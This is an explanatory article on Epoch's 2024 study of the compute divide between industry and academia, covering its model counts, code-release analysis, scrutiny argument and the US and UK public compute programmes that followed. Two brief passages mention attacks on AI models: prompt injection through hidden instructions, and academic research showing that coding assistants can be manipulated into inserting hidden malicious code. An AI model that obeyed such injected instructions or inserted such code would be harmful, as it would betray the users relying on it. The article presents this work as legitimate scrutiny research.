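# Epoch's 2024 study of the compute divide between industry and academia

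## The study and its count of who trains large models

The compute divide is the gap between industry and academia in the computing power they can use for machine learning research. Compute means the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the hardware that supplies it. University labs produced most of the compute-heavy models of the early 2010s, but ten years later they produced few, and companies had replaced them. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured this shift and argued that it would reduce independent examination of powerful models.

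The paper's six authors are Tamay Besiroglu, Sage Andrus Bergerson, Amelia Michael, Lennart Heim, Xueyun Luo and Neil Thompson. Their affiliations were Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI; MIT FutureTech, a project at MIT's computer science laboratory; the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group; and New York, Brown and Cornell universities. The work goes back at least to July 2022, when FutureTech hosted a workshop on the compute divide. The authors thank its participants in the paper. A grant record, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Sage Bergerson*, lists a $2,500 stipend from March 2023 for five months of her part-time work on the paper. The record also lists reduced scrutiny of industry models as a risk the project would address, so that concern predates the paper's publication in January 2024.

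Epoch's 2024 study examines how a widening compute divide between industry and academia changes machine learning research, and how it affects scientists' ability to obtain, study and test models. Its main evidence is a count of who builds large models, which bears much more directly on the first question than on the second.

### Training compute and its growth

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware.) By convention, the figure covers only the run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that developers generally do not report the computing used for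 everything else. Developing a model therefore takes more computing than the figure suggests.

There are two ways to estimate the number of operations used to train a model. One is to count them from the model's size and the amount of training data. For a language model, the usual approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, and 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter per token. The other is to multiply the hours the chips ran by their top speed and by the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI's *Records*, part of the documentation for its database of models, applies both methods to Meta's Llama 2-70B. The first gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second uses 1.72 million hours on GPUs, the chips used for most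 machine learning, at 40% of an advertised speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and gives about 7.7 × 10²³.

The two figures agree to within 10%, but Llama 2 is unusually well documented. For many older models, Epoch's researchers had to guess the chip from the year of publication and assume that it ran at 10% of its top speed. Such errors would make a close comparison of two models unreliable, but they matter less when ranking models into quarters, because the models differ by factors of thousands or millions.

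The growth figures in the study come from an earlier paper that shares two of its authors. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted trends to the training compute of 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the two-year doubling associated with Moore's law for computer chips. From about 2010, it doubled about every six months. Starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, large corporations trained a separate class of very large models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the time.

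Over ten years, compute that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, while compute that doubles every six months grows about a million-fold. A university with a flat budget, which gains only from better chips, falls behind by a factor of tens of thousands. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models above tens of millions of dollars. They note that even medium-sized versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could be too expensive for an academic project to train. The six-month doubling has roughly held since then. Epoch later estimated that training compute grows four to five times a year, which means it doubles every five or six months.

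### How the count works

The study used the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues had begun, which by then held over 650 models. To be included, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and meet at least one of the dataset's five criteria for notability: at least 1,000 citations, historical importance, an advance on the state of the art, deployment in a notable setting, or wide use.

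Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the last two tests, deployment and use, because they favour industry whatever the merit of the model. A company can put a model in front of a large customer base almost at once, and a university usually cannot. Many of the systems that qualified only through these tests came from companies; they cite Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and AlphaFold2 as examples. Keeping such systems would have biased the sample towards the study's conclusion. They also replaced the fixed threshold of 1,000 citations with a requirement that a paper rank in the top tenth of machine learning publications from the same five-year period.

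That change helps with comparisons across decades, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of recent work. Citations take years to accumulate, and a paper from the end of a five-year period is still compared with papers from its beginning, whereas a benchmark record is visible on the day of release. An academic model that becomes important as other researchers gradually adopt it will enter the dataset late, so the academic share for the newest years is probably a little too low in any edition of the count. Company models can be delayed in the same way, though more of them qualify through a benchmark record.

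The study next considered size, classifying a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among notable models of its time. This threshold changes over time, so a model from 2012 can qualify with an amount of compute that would be trivial in 2022. Epoch's public database now uses the term differently, for any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, whatever its date. Only the study's relative definition can be used to identify who was building the big models of 1995 or 2012.

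Last, the authors sorted the models by who made them, into academia, industry, collaborations between the two, and other. The definition of a collaboration is partly a convention. Under Epoch's current documentation, at least 30% of a model's authors must come from each side, so a paper with nine company authors and one university author would not count.

### What the authors found

Academic labs produced around 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the first years of the 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers have dominated since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022, leaving about 19% for academia, collaborations and everyone else. Collaborations have accounted for about 20% of large-scale models since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. These percentages cover different periods, so they don't add up to 100.

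The authors interpret the rise in collaborations between industry and academia as a precursor to industry's dominance, since academics can move to companies through such collaborations. This is plausible and fits the timing, but the count cannot confirm it because it does not track individual researchers.

A second count used a fixed threshold of one billion parameters. Of the 23 models above it that appeared in 2022, industry labs alone made 16, academic institutions alone made one, and collaborations or other kinds of organisation made the remaining six. Twenty-three is a small number, but the result agrees with the first count and does not depend on the choice of a top quarter.

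The gap was widest among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data by predicting missing parts of it. These include language models and many image generators. The largest one from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model. The difference is partly because industry kept training larger models after 2020, though no academic team had overtaken ProtT5-XXL in that time.

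The divide "may be less pronounced" in China, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. They observe that Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, though they give no percentage. They point to government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose funding and compute for training such models they call unrivalled. This suggests that the retreat of non-commercial labs depends on what governments choose to fund.

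### How much weight a count can bear

This count is good evidence about who builds large models. A few misclassified papers or late citations couldn't explain a fall from 65% to 10%. Single-year figures are less reliable. The top quarter of 650 models is about 160, spread over several decades, so the 81% for 2022 is probably based on a few dozen models at most.

The measure is also relative. If companies start to train many huge models, the threshold for the top quarter rises, so academia's share can fall even if its models use more compute every year. Each model above the threshold counts once, whether it barely passed or used a thousand times the required compute, so the share doesn't show how far ahead the leaders are.

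The count also does not show what caused the trend, since lack of money, lack of engineers and a preference for other research topics would all produce the same curve. It leaves out most of what universities do, too. The *Research and Development* chapter of the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found industry ahead in notable models and academia ahead in highly cited research. Most importantly, a lab that could never afford to train a large language model may still be able to test one if it has access.

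### The figures since

The AI Index has continued a broader version of the count every year. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which 87 (91.6%) came from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, one from academia and two from other organisations. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a paper on access and funding in computer science, reports that Epoch found no notable model of 2024 that originated in academia.

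These numbers cover all notable models, while the 2024 study's 65% and 10% cover only the top quarter by compute, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Including small, cheap models should raise universities' share, but the criteria for notability have also changed in ways that should lower it. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model now qualifies if it has over a million monthly users or cost over $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is more). To qualify by citations, it needs over 5,000. Besiroglu and colleagues had removed the test of wide use because it favours companies, and a cost test plainly does too.

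Timing also skews the count toward industry. The 2026 figures use a snapshot from 12 February 2026, when a typical 2025 paper had been out for only months, leaving it little time to collect 5,000 citations. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is selected manually and is not a census, and that totals for past years change as Epoch adds entries. The previous edition reported industry's share rising from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024. So large a rise in one year is probably due in part to academic models that had not yet been recognised.

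Sorting models by sector also understates universities' involvement. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models of 2025, but only one model in the whole list counts as academic, so at least three of Tsinghua's must be in another category. Universities still help build notable models, but almost always with a partner.

All of these counts draw on Epoch's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Repeating the original top-quarter measure would also be harder now, because Epoch has training compute figures for only 38% of the models in its database, and several leading companies have stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate them.

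*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Epoch researchers, offers a different kind of check by looking at who owns the machines. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies owned just under 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest was in mixed ownership.

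The dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments announce their computers more readily than companies do, so the missing systems are mostly corporate and the true shift toward industry may be larger. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, with hardware that cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million for each of the most expensive government machines. Epoch AI more recently estimated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

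The public share overstates how much computing power universities own, because it also counts national laboratories and other government bodies. But universities can also rent time on companies' chips. Pilz and colleagues think this helps only up to a point, because beyond a few thousand chips, even a short rental can cost more than academic researchers can pay, and they fall back on smaller models.

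## What published papers show about hardware, topics and openness

Besiroglu and colleagues also analysed published papers, most of which do not introduce a large model. They looked at what hardware researchers used, which topics and models they studied, and whether they released their code. These four analyses are rougher than the count of models, and later work supports some of them better than others.

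### The hardware behind the papers

The study compares the hardware reported in papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It measures the peak theoretical speed of each team's chips in FLOP/s. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without them. About 30% of the industry teams reported more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

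It is unclear how many papers these figures are based on. The results chart lists 2,333 papers, probably the whole conference, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519, and the authors could infer compute for only 109 models. That section also refers to total training compute, whereas the chart shows hardware speed. If 109 is the right number, the comparison covers about a fifth of the sample, and papers that gave enough detail may differ from the rest.

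The factor of five also compares means, which a few teams with enormous clusters can raise substantially. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found a smaller gap in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and measured capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs in each paper's largest reported set-up by the chips' peak speed. Papers with industry participation reported 85% more capacity than papers without it, after adjustment for year, conference and topic. The gap is smaller partly because they used logarithms, which limit the influence of the biggest clusters, and compared papers on similar topics. Some of industry's lead at NeurIPS may come from working on topics that need more hardware.

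Missing information is a problem here too, since only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in how often papers with and without industry authors reported these details. That is mildly reassuring about the NeurIPS comparison as well, though the conferences are different.

### Compute-heavy topics and released models

The study used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to test whether academics' share of papers falls in topics that need more computing. It covered about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest machine learning topics. It compared the number of compute-related words in the abstracts with the share of papers whose authors all had academic affiliations. A 10% rise in these words in a topic was associated with a 1.73% fall in that share. The fall was steeper in language topics,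 reaching 2.76% in language modelling.

The effect is modest. Each 10% rise in the frequency of compute-related words goes with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. Over the decade, these words became about 18% more common in academic abstracts and 33% more common in industry abstracts, which would go with a fall of about 3% to 6%. Academia's share of large-scale models fell far more, from 65% to 10%.

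The word list is the weakest part of the analysis. Epoch collected the abstracts of models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP and picked out common words that it expected to go with large-scale computing. "GPU" and "parallelism" are reasonable choices, but the list also contains "GPT", "Megatron", "Gshard", "175b" and "530B", the names and sizes of models built by companies. Company researchers are more likely than others to write abstracts about their own companies' models, so the choice of words creates some of the correlation with industry. Other words are too general. "Memory", for example, also appears in "long short-term memory", the name of a type of neural network that a student can train on a single GPU.

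Model names can't account for the whole result, because OpenAI did not release the first GPT until 2018 and the other names are newer. Besiroglu and colleagues also say that the association holds under justifiable changes to the list, particularly in natural language processing. They refer to checks in their code but do not give the results in the paper.

The academic-only share of papers on a topic can fall without academics leaving the topic. If a professor starts writing papers with a colleague at Google, those papers don't count as academic-only, even if the professor's research hasn't changed.

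The study also predicted that academics who could not train large models would turn to those that companies release. As an example, the authors searched NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2022 for BERT, Google's language model, and two of its variants. They counted papers that modified BERT or investigated how it works, but not those that only used it for comparison. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

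Part of that growth came from NeurIPS itself getting bigger. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) report in *Position* that the conference accepted 1,427 papers in 2019 and roughly 2,300 in 2021, so BERT's share may only have doubled. More importantly, the BERT count includes papers by company researchers, so it shows that BERT became popular but not that academics in particular turned to it.

Later work provides better evidence for the prediction. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 to study foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. About three quarters of the papers had a senior author in academia, and researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Hicsonmez and colleagues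 studied which earlier code researchers build on, and concluded that much recent progress starts from foundation models with downloadable parameters, even where the developer has kept the training code and data private.

### Who releases code

The evidence on openness comes from 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. (The study gives the size of the wider sample as 565 in one place and 519 in another.) Epoch recorded what share of each paper's authors worked in industry and whether its code was public. Sixty-nine of the papers (73%) had public code.

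Besiroglu and colleagues analysed these papers with logistic regression, a method that works with odds: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Their coefficient for industry authorship is −1.52. This is the change in the logarithm of the odds of releasing code when a team goes from all academic to all industry, with the year and the number of authors held constant. The conversion into probabilities has three steps:

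1. The odds ratio is e^(−1.52) ≈ 0.22, so an all-industry team has 0.22 times the odds of an all-academic team.
2. Of the all-academic teams, 81.4% released their code, which gives odds of 0.814 / 0.186 ≈ 4.38.
3. Multiplying the two gives 4.38 × 0.22 ≈ 0.96, and odds of 0.96 correspond to a probability of 0.96 / 1.96 ≈ 49%.

The predicted rate of code release falls from 81% to 49% for industry-only teams. The study's main text describes these teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but the drop is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms.

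The estimate is also very imprecise. With a standard error of 0.719, the 95% interval runs from about −2.93 to −0.11 for the coefficient and from about 0.05 to 0.9 for the odds ratio. Starting from the same 81.4%, the release rate for all-industry teams could be between 19% and 80%. The gap could therefore be very large or very small, though the interval narrowly excludes zero. Only 25 papers in the sample lacked public code, and the regression estimates six effects from them. The average share of industry authors was 27%, so the figure for all-industry teams depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

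The odds of releasing code depended at least as much on publication year as on industry authorship, and were about eight times as high in 2021 as in the regression's base year.

A much larger analysis, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent gap between the sectors. It used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven kinds of documentation, including open code, open data and a description of the hardware. For each kind, conference and year, it compared the rate among academic papers with the rate among papers with at least one industry author. Academic papers had the higher rate in 177 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie, a split that chance could easily produce. Academic papers generally led until 2017, and industry papers have led since 2018. Over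 the whole period, the share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%.

Both results can be right. Code is only one of the seven items in the larger analysis, and the tally shows which group was ahead but not by how much. The larger analysis also counts a paper with one industry author and five academics as industry, whereas the 49% figure is for teams with no academics. Still, 94 papers are a weak basis for a general claim about industry secrecy, and the gap among published papers is probably small now. In medical AI, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) reports that industry papers share code only slightly less often than others.

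Coakley and colleagues suggest that industry's improvement may be partly due to selection. The proportion of papers with industry authors has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. The work companies still publish may be close to academic research, with code that no longer gives them a commercial edge. In that case, industry papers would look more open because companies had stopped publishing the work they wanted to protect, which no analysis of published papers can detect.

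The long rise in code sharing may also have ended. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they followed, including three that Coakley and colleagues had also covered. They did not separate industry papers from academic ones.

### Lack of compute or choice of topic

Besiroglu and colleagues say the compute divide "has coincided with" the smaller presence of academic-only teams in compute-heavy research, a weaker claim than causation. They give four reasons for the gap in hardware. Universities have less money for chips. Universities also have fewer engineers who can run large clusters, because individuals and small teams do most PhD research. Many leading industry labs belong to cloud companies or partner with them, so they get computing free or at a discount. Finally, academics study a wider range of questions, many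 of which need little compute, while companies concentrate on work they can sell.

Preferring problems that need little computing is a choice rather than a constraint, and the difference affects what a government could do about the gap. Free computing time would help a researcher who can't afford GPUs, but it wouldn't change the plans of one who prefers a problem that needs only a laptop. In practice, choice and constraint are hard to separate. Students who know they will never have a thousand GPUs may learn to prefer questions they can answer with one, and their published papers would look the same either way.

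*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) made a more serious attempt to identify a cause. It used the sudden, unexpected rise of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in 2012, when a network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The data cover 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, which deep learning changed, and the other 47 were in fields it had affected much less.

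Ahmed and Wahed used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the surprise. The method finds a weighted mix of other conferences that closely matches the AI conferences before 2012, then follows that mix after 2012. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual number of papers and the number for the mix. They calculated it twice, first counting a paper in full for every group with an author on it, then dividing the credit among the authors.

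| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, counted in full | With credit divided |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

Two checks on the companies' result support the design. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect at software engineering conferences, where there should be none, and no effect at the AI conferences when they tested 2009 as a false date for the surprise.

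The top 50 universities gained almost as much as the large technology companies, so the divide is not simply between industry and academia. Most of the growth in industry's papers came from working with universities. Joint papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by about eight. The companies mostly chose elite partners. Their joint papers with the top 50 universities rose by 26 a year, and those with universities ranked 301 to 500 rose by four. This supports the suspicion that collaboration accounts for some of the fall in academic-only papers.

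Ahmed and Wahed's study is good evidence that the rise of deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large private datasets more valuable and started a contest for talent. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018. To isolate the effect of compute, they added an estimate of the compute used for the best-known models of each year. But the estimate is one number per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew quickly after 2012 would fit about as well.

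In abstracts at one large AI conference, researchers from lower-ranked universities mentioned GPUs less often and wrote more about older methods such as support vector machines, which take much less compute to train. A shortage of compute could explain this, but so could a shortage of people who knew deep learning.

### Many papers but few large models

Academics still write most of the papers on foundation models. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry. They report no strong correlation between a paper's computing resources and its sector. This appears to conflict with a count showing that universities train almost none of the largest models.

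Most research on foundation models does not involve training one from scratch. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. Another 36% dealt with adapting existing models, and 49% with running them. The median paper used four GPUs.

Meta used 1.72 million GPU-hours to train Llama 2-70B, which would have taken a lab with four of the same chips about 49 years. But the finished model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, which fits easily on four 80-gigabyte chips, so the same lab can run experiments on the model as long as Meta lets people download it.

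Averages for the two sectors can look alike because most papers from either side use modest hardware and a small number use a great deal. In Hao and colleagues' data, the mean was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median. They found that industry dominated the top of the range when they measured computing speed instead of the number of GPUs. A count of large-scale models includes only that top end, whereas a count of papers gives a project with four GPUs the same weight as one with four thousand.

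The finding of no strong correlation calls for some caution because most GPU use goes unreported. Hao and colleagues had GPU counts for only about 17% of papers, partly because their software missed some. In a check of 312 papers, human readers found the count in 172 and the language model found it in 116. Surveyed authors often said they had used more GPUs than their papers stated.

Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between the hardware a paper used and its citations. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported hardware capability each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher. Adding hardware to their statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in rank.

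This is encouraging for academics with small budgets, but the comparison is between papers on the same topic. It doesn't measure what researchers lose if they can't afford to work on a topic, and it leaves out the technical reports in which companies describe many of their largest models.

The hardware used for a typical paper is improving, but much more slowly than the hardware used for the largest models. In the papers studied by Chen and colleagues, median reported capacity rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers used newer chips and somewhat more of them. If training compute for the largest models doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, although some of that growth comes from longer training runs.

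GPU counts also miss a growing kind of research, in which researchers query a company's model over the internet. Chen and colleagues point out that these researchers may report no hardware of their own, even though the company uses a lot of it to answer them. What these researchers can study depends on the price of access and how much of the model the company lets them see.

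## The argument about scrutiny, the recommendations and what followed

Among the effects of the compute divide, the loss of scrutiny of powerful models concerned Besiroglu and colleagues most. By scrutiny they mean testing, validation and critical evaluation. They argued in five steps:

1. Companies train most of the largest models.
2. Companies share their models, code and data less freely than universities do.
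3. Companies may have too little reason to examine their own products thoroughly.
4. Academics work at a distance from the companies and tend to publish the faults they find.
5. The most powerful models will therefore get less scrutiny.

### Evidence and reasoning in the argument

The study's data strongly support only the claim about who trains large models. Its evidence that companies share less is an imprecise comparison of code release at NeurIPS, and a much larger analysis later found no consistent gap.

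Otherwise they reason from incentives. A company that publishes its methods helps its competitors, and its reputation suffers if someone misuses a model it released. But they also list reasons for companies to publish. Papers impress investors and potential recruits, and publishing an idea can stop a rival from patenting it. Outsiders may also test and improve a free model at no cost to its developer. Reasoning alone can't settle which incentives will prove stronger, and in practice some companies let anyone download their models while others won't even disclose how much compute they used.

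Stanford HAI's more recent figures, from 2026, cover the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers released 80 of them without training code and offered 45 through an API, which lets outsiders query a model running on the company's own computers. Companies clearly keep a great deal to themselves, but the figures can't show that universities would have shared more, because only one of the 95 models was academic. Outsiders can also still scrutinize a model without its training code. They can't repeat the training, but they can test how the finished model behaves and, if they can download it, study its internal workings.

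The claim about companies' incentives is supported only by reasoning. Buyers understand little about the risks of AI, so a safer product may not sell better. Regulators also understand little about them, which makes safety rules hard to write and enforce. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust online, are spread so widely that the company responsible bears little of the harm itself. Being first to market may also be more profitable than testing carefully. These arguments are plausible, but the study has no data on how much testing companies do or whether the amount has changed.

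The paper also concedes that companies have good reasons to test their models, since a developer that understands a model's limits can build a more useful one. Companies can also observe how their systems work with large numbers of real users, which academics rarely can. (The paper says these settings "are accessible in academic research", but the contrast makes sense only if a "not" is missing.) On this view, industry and academia look for different problems, so some would be missed if either stopped looking.

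The authors rely mainly on one case to argue that academics are independent. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, had authors at Google, and Google reportedly dismissed one of them because of it. A tenured professor doesn't run that risk. One dismissal shows how a company can treat a critic on its staff, but not how often academics criticise companies' models. Many academics also write papers with companies, and a researcher who depends on a company for funding or access has some reason to be careful about criticising it.

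Publishing a model's faults can also do harm. The authors mention prompt injection, a technique researchers have made public, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They still expect open research to lead to better results than "security through obscurity".

Even if the first four steps are right, the conclusion holds only if universities can't properly test models they didn't train. The argument therefore depends more on access to models than on the number of chips a university owns, but the study has much better data on compute than on access. It doesn't measure scrutiny directly, for example by counting outside tests or the faults that outsiders found.

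The study's discussion of sharing compares the present with an imagined world in which universities hold most of the compute, but its conclusion refers to "dwindling scrutiny", which implies a decline over time. Scrutiny could be lower than in the imagined world and still increase every year.

### What the authors recommended

Besiroglu and colleagues did not ask governments to give universities as much compute as companies have. They wanted public compute to go to research that companies would probably neglect, and they named four kinds:

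- work that helps people examine and understand large models, including interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output
- research on safety, security and robustness
- open models for needs that bring little profit, such as neglected tropical diseases, climate change and languages with few digital resources
- uncertain ideas with a high potential reward, especially ones that combine AI with traditionally academic fields

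"The Compute Divide in Machine Learning" argues that any increase in academic compute should be accompanied by efforts to reduce risk and share benefits fairly. By this standard, even a small programme could succeed without narrowing the compute divide. A programme that paid only for research companies would have done anyway could fail, however large it was.

Second, they proposed supporting open science, above all the sharing of trained models. They cited BigScience, a largely volunteer project that built the open language model BLOOM with help from GENCI, a French public computing body.

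For models that companies won't release, the study recommended structured access, which means letting researchers use a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. OpenAI had done this with GPT-3 and Meta with OPT-175B, but there were no standard rules. The study left the hardest questions open, including how much access thorough research requires, how to protect trade secrets, and how to stop well-connected institutions from getting most of the places. It suggested that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public programme that gives researchers compute, data and models, could set a standard.

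Finally, they proposed a task force on third-party auditing, in which an independent outsider checks a developer's claims about its system. The task force would study how to carry out and pay for audits, which systems to start with and how to handle confidential information. The authors presented audits partly as a substitute in case academics could no longer provide enough scrutiny.

### Public compute in the United States

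The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, the month the study appeared. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts over 800 research projects.

Much of what the pilot offers comes from companies. NSF lists contributions of $30 million from the chip maker NVIDIA, including $24 million of computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society, which is close to the structured access that Besiroglu and colleagues had in mind. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model, but for work on climate change. Such gifts let academics use models they couldn't otherwise afford, but also make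 independent researchers depend on companies they may need to criticise.

In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations center, which will turn the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service. The money pays for management and coordination and can't directly fund research or new equipment, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for bids. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF opened that call a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

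Public compute does not automatically reach the universities that have the least. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the US, made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The data predate NAIRR, so the pilot may have done better, but the operations center will have to deal with the same imbalance.

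### Public compute in Britain

The UK has built more hardware of its own. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. By November 2026, the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed Zenith at Cambridge in place of Dawn.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If the current trend continues, training compute for the largest models will grow about a thousandfold over the same five years, so public researchers would fall further behind the leading companies despite the expansion.

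A government-commissioned evaluation of AIRR's first phase, published in November 2026, was very positive (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Most users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. These survey answers are users' own judgements, and the evaluation covers only the start of the programme.

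AIRR had enough capacity for its users in that period, but the evaluators saw early signs of a shortage as the government gave start-ups more computing time through its venture fund, Sovereign AI. A separate report by the consultants Technopolis estimated that national facilities meet around 15% of British demand for advanced compute and just under a third of academic demand. Its survey probably included too many users of national facilities, so the true shares may be lower.

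### How much went to safety research

NAIRR began with the kind of targeting that Besiroglu and colleagues recommended. Its first call in 2024 invited projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 35 won access, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. The programme later widened, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust" is now the last of four goals on NSF's list, after faster discovery, a larger workforce and greater use of AI resources.

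NSF has reported how many teams and students the pilot supported, but not what share of its projects involved safety or evaluation. The 35 first-round projects are about 4% of the more than 800 so far, but the overall share is probably higher because later rounds also supported such work. Two of the five projects in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* fall into this category. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Northeastern University hosts the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for studying what happens inside large language models. NSF chose these examples for publicity, so they can't be used to estimate the overall share, but they do show academics scrutinising models with public compute.

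The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how NSF's AI grants, though not its compute, were divided among research areas. It used a random sample of 100 awards a year from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022, sorted by hand from their titles and abstracts. About 10–15% of AI funding went to "trustworthy AI", a category that includes privacy and fairness. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability about 2%. The sorting involved a lot of judgement, and many of the sampled awards did not concern AI. Still, if NAIRR's allocations resemble NSF's earlier grants, most of its compute goes to work outside these areas.

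AIRR's public calls have other priorities. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) invited proposals in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and for AI that automates scientific discovery. The *AIRR compute opportunity* from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has the same list. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* adds fundamental AI research and national security. Interpretability might count as fundamental research, but none of these lists mentions AI safety or evaluation. Some of the work the calls support fits the study's other priorities, such as research with high potential rewards, though companies already invest heavily in AI for medicine and materials.

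In Britain, compute for safety research comes through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The roadmap guarantees the institute dedicated compute, although the trade association techUK noted that the new allocation system needed more detail. The institute passes some of this compute on to other groups. Geodesic Research, a group funded by philanthropy, used Isambard-AI for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) and says the work was possible only because of the institute's support. Public compute that reaches independent safety researchers this way does not appear in AIRR's open calls or its count of university projects.

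### The size of these programmes

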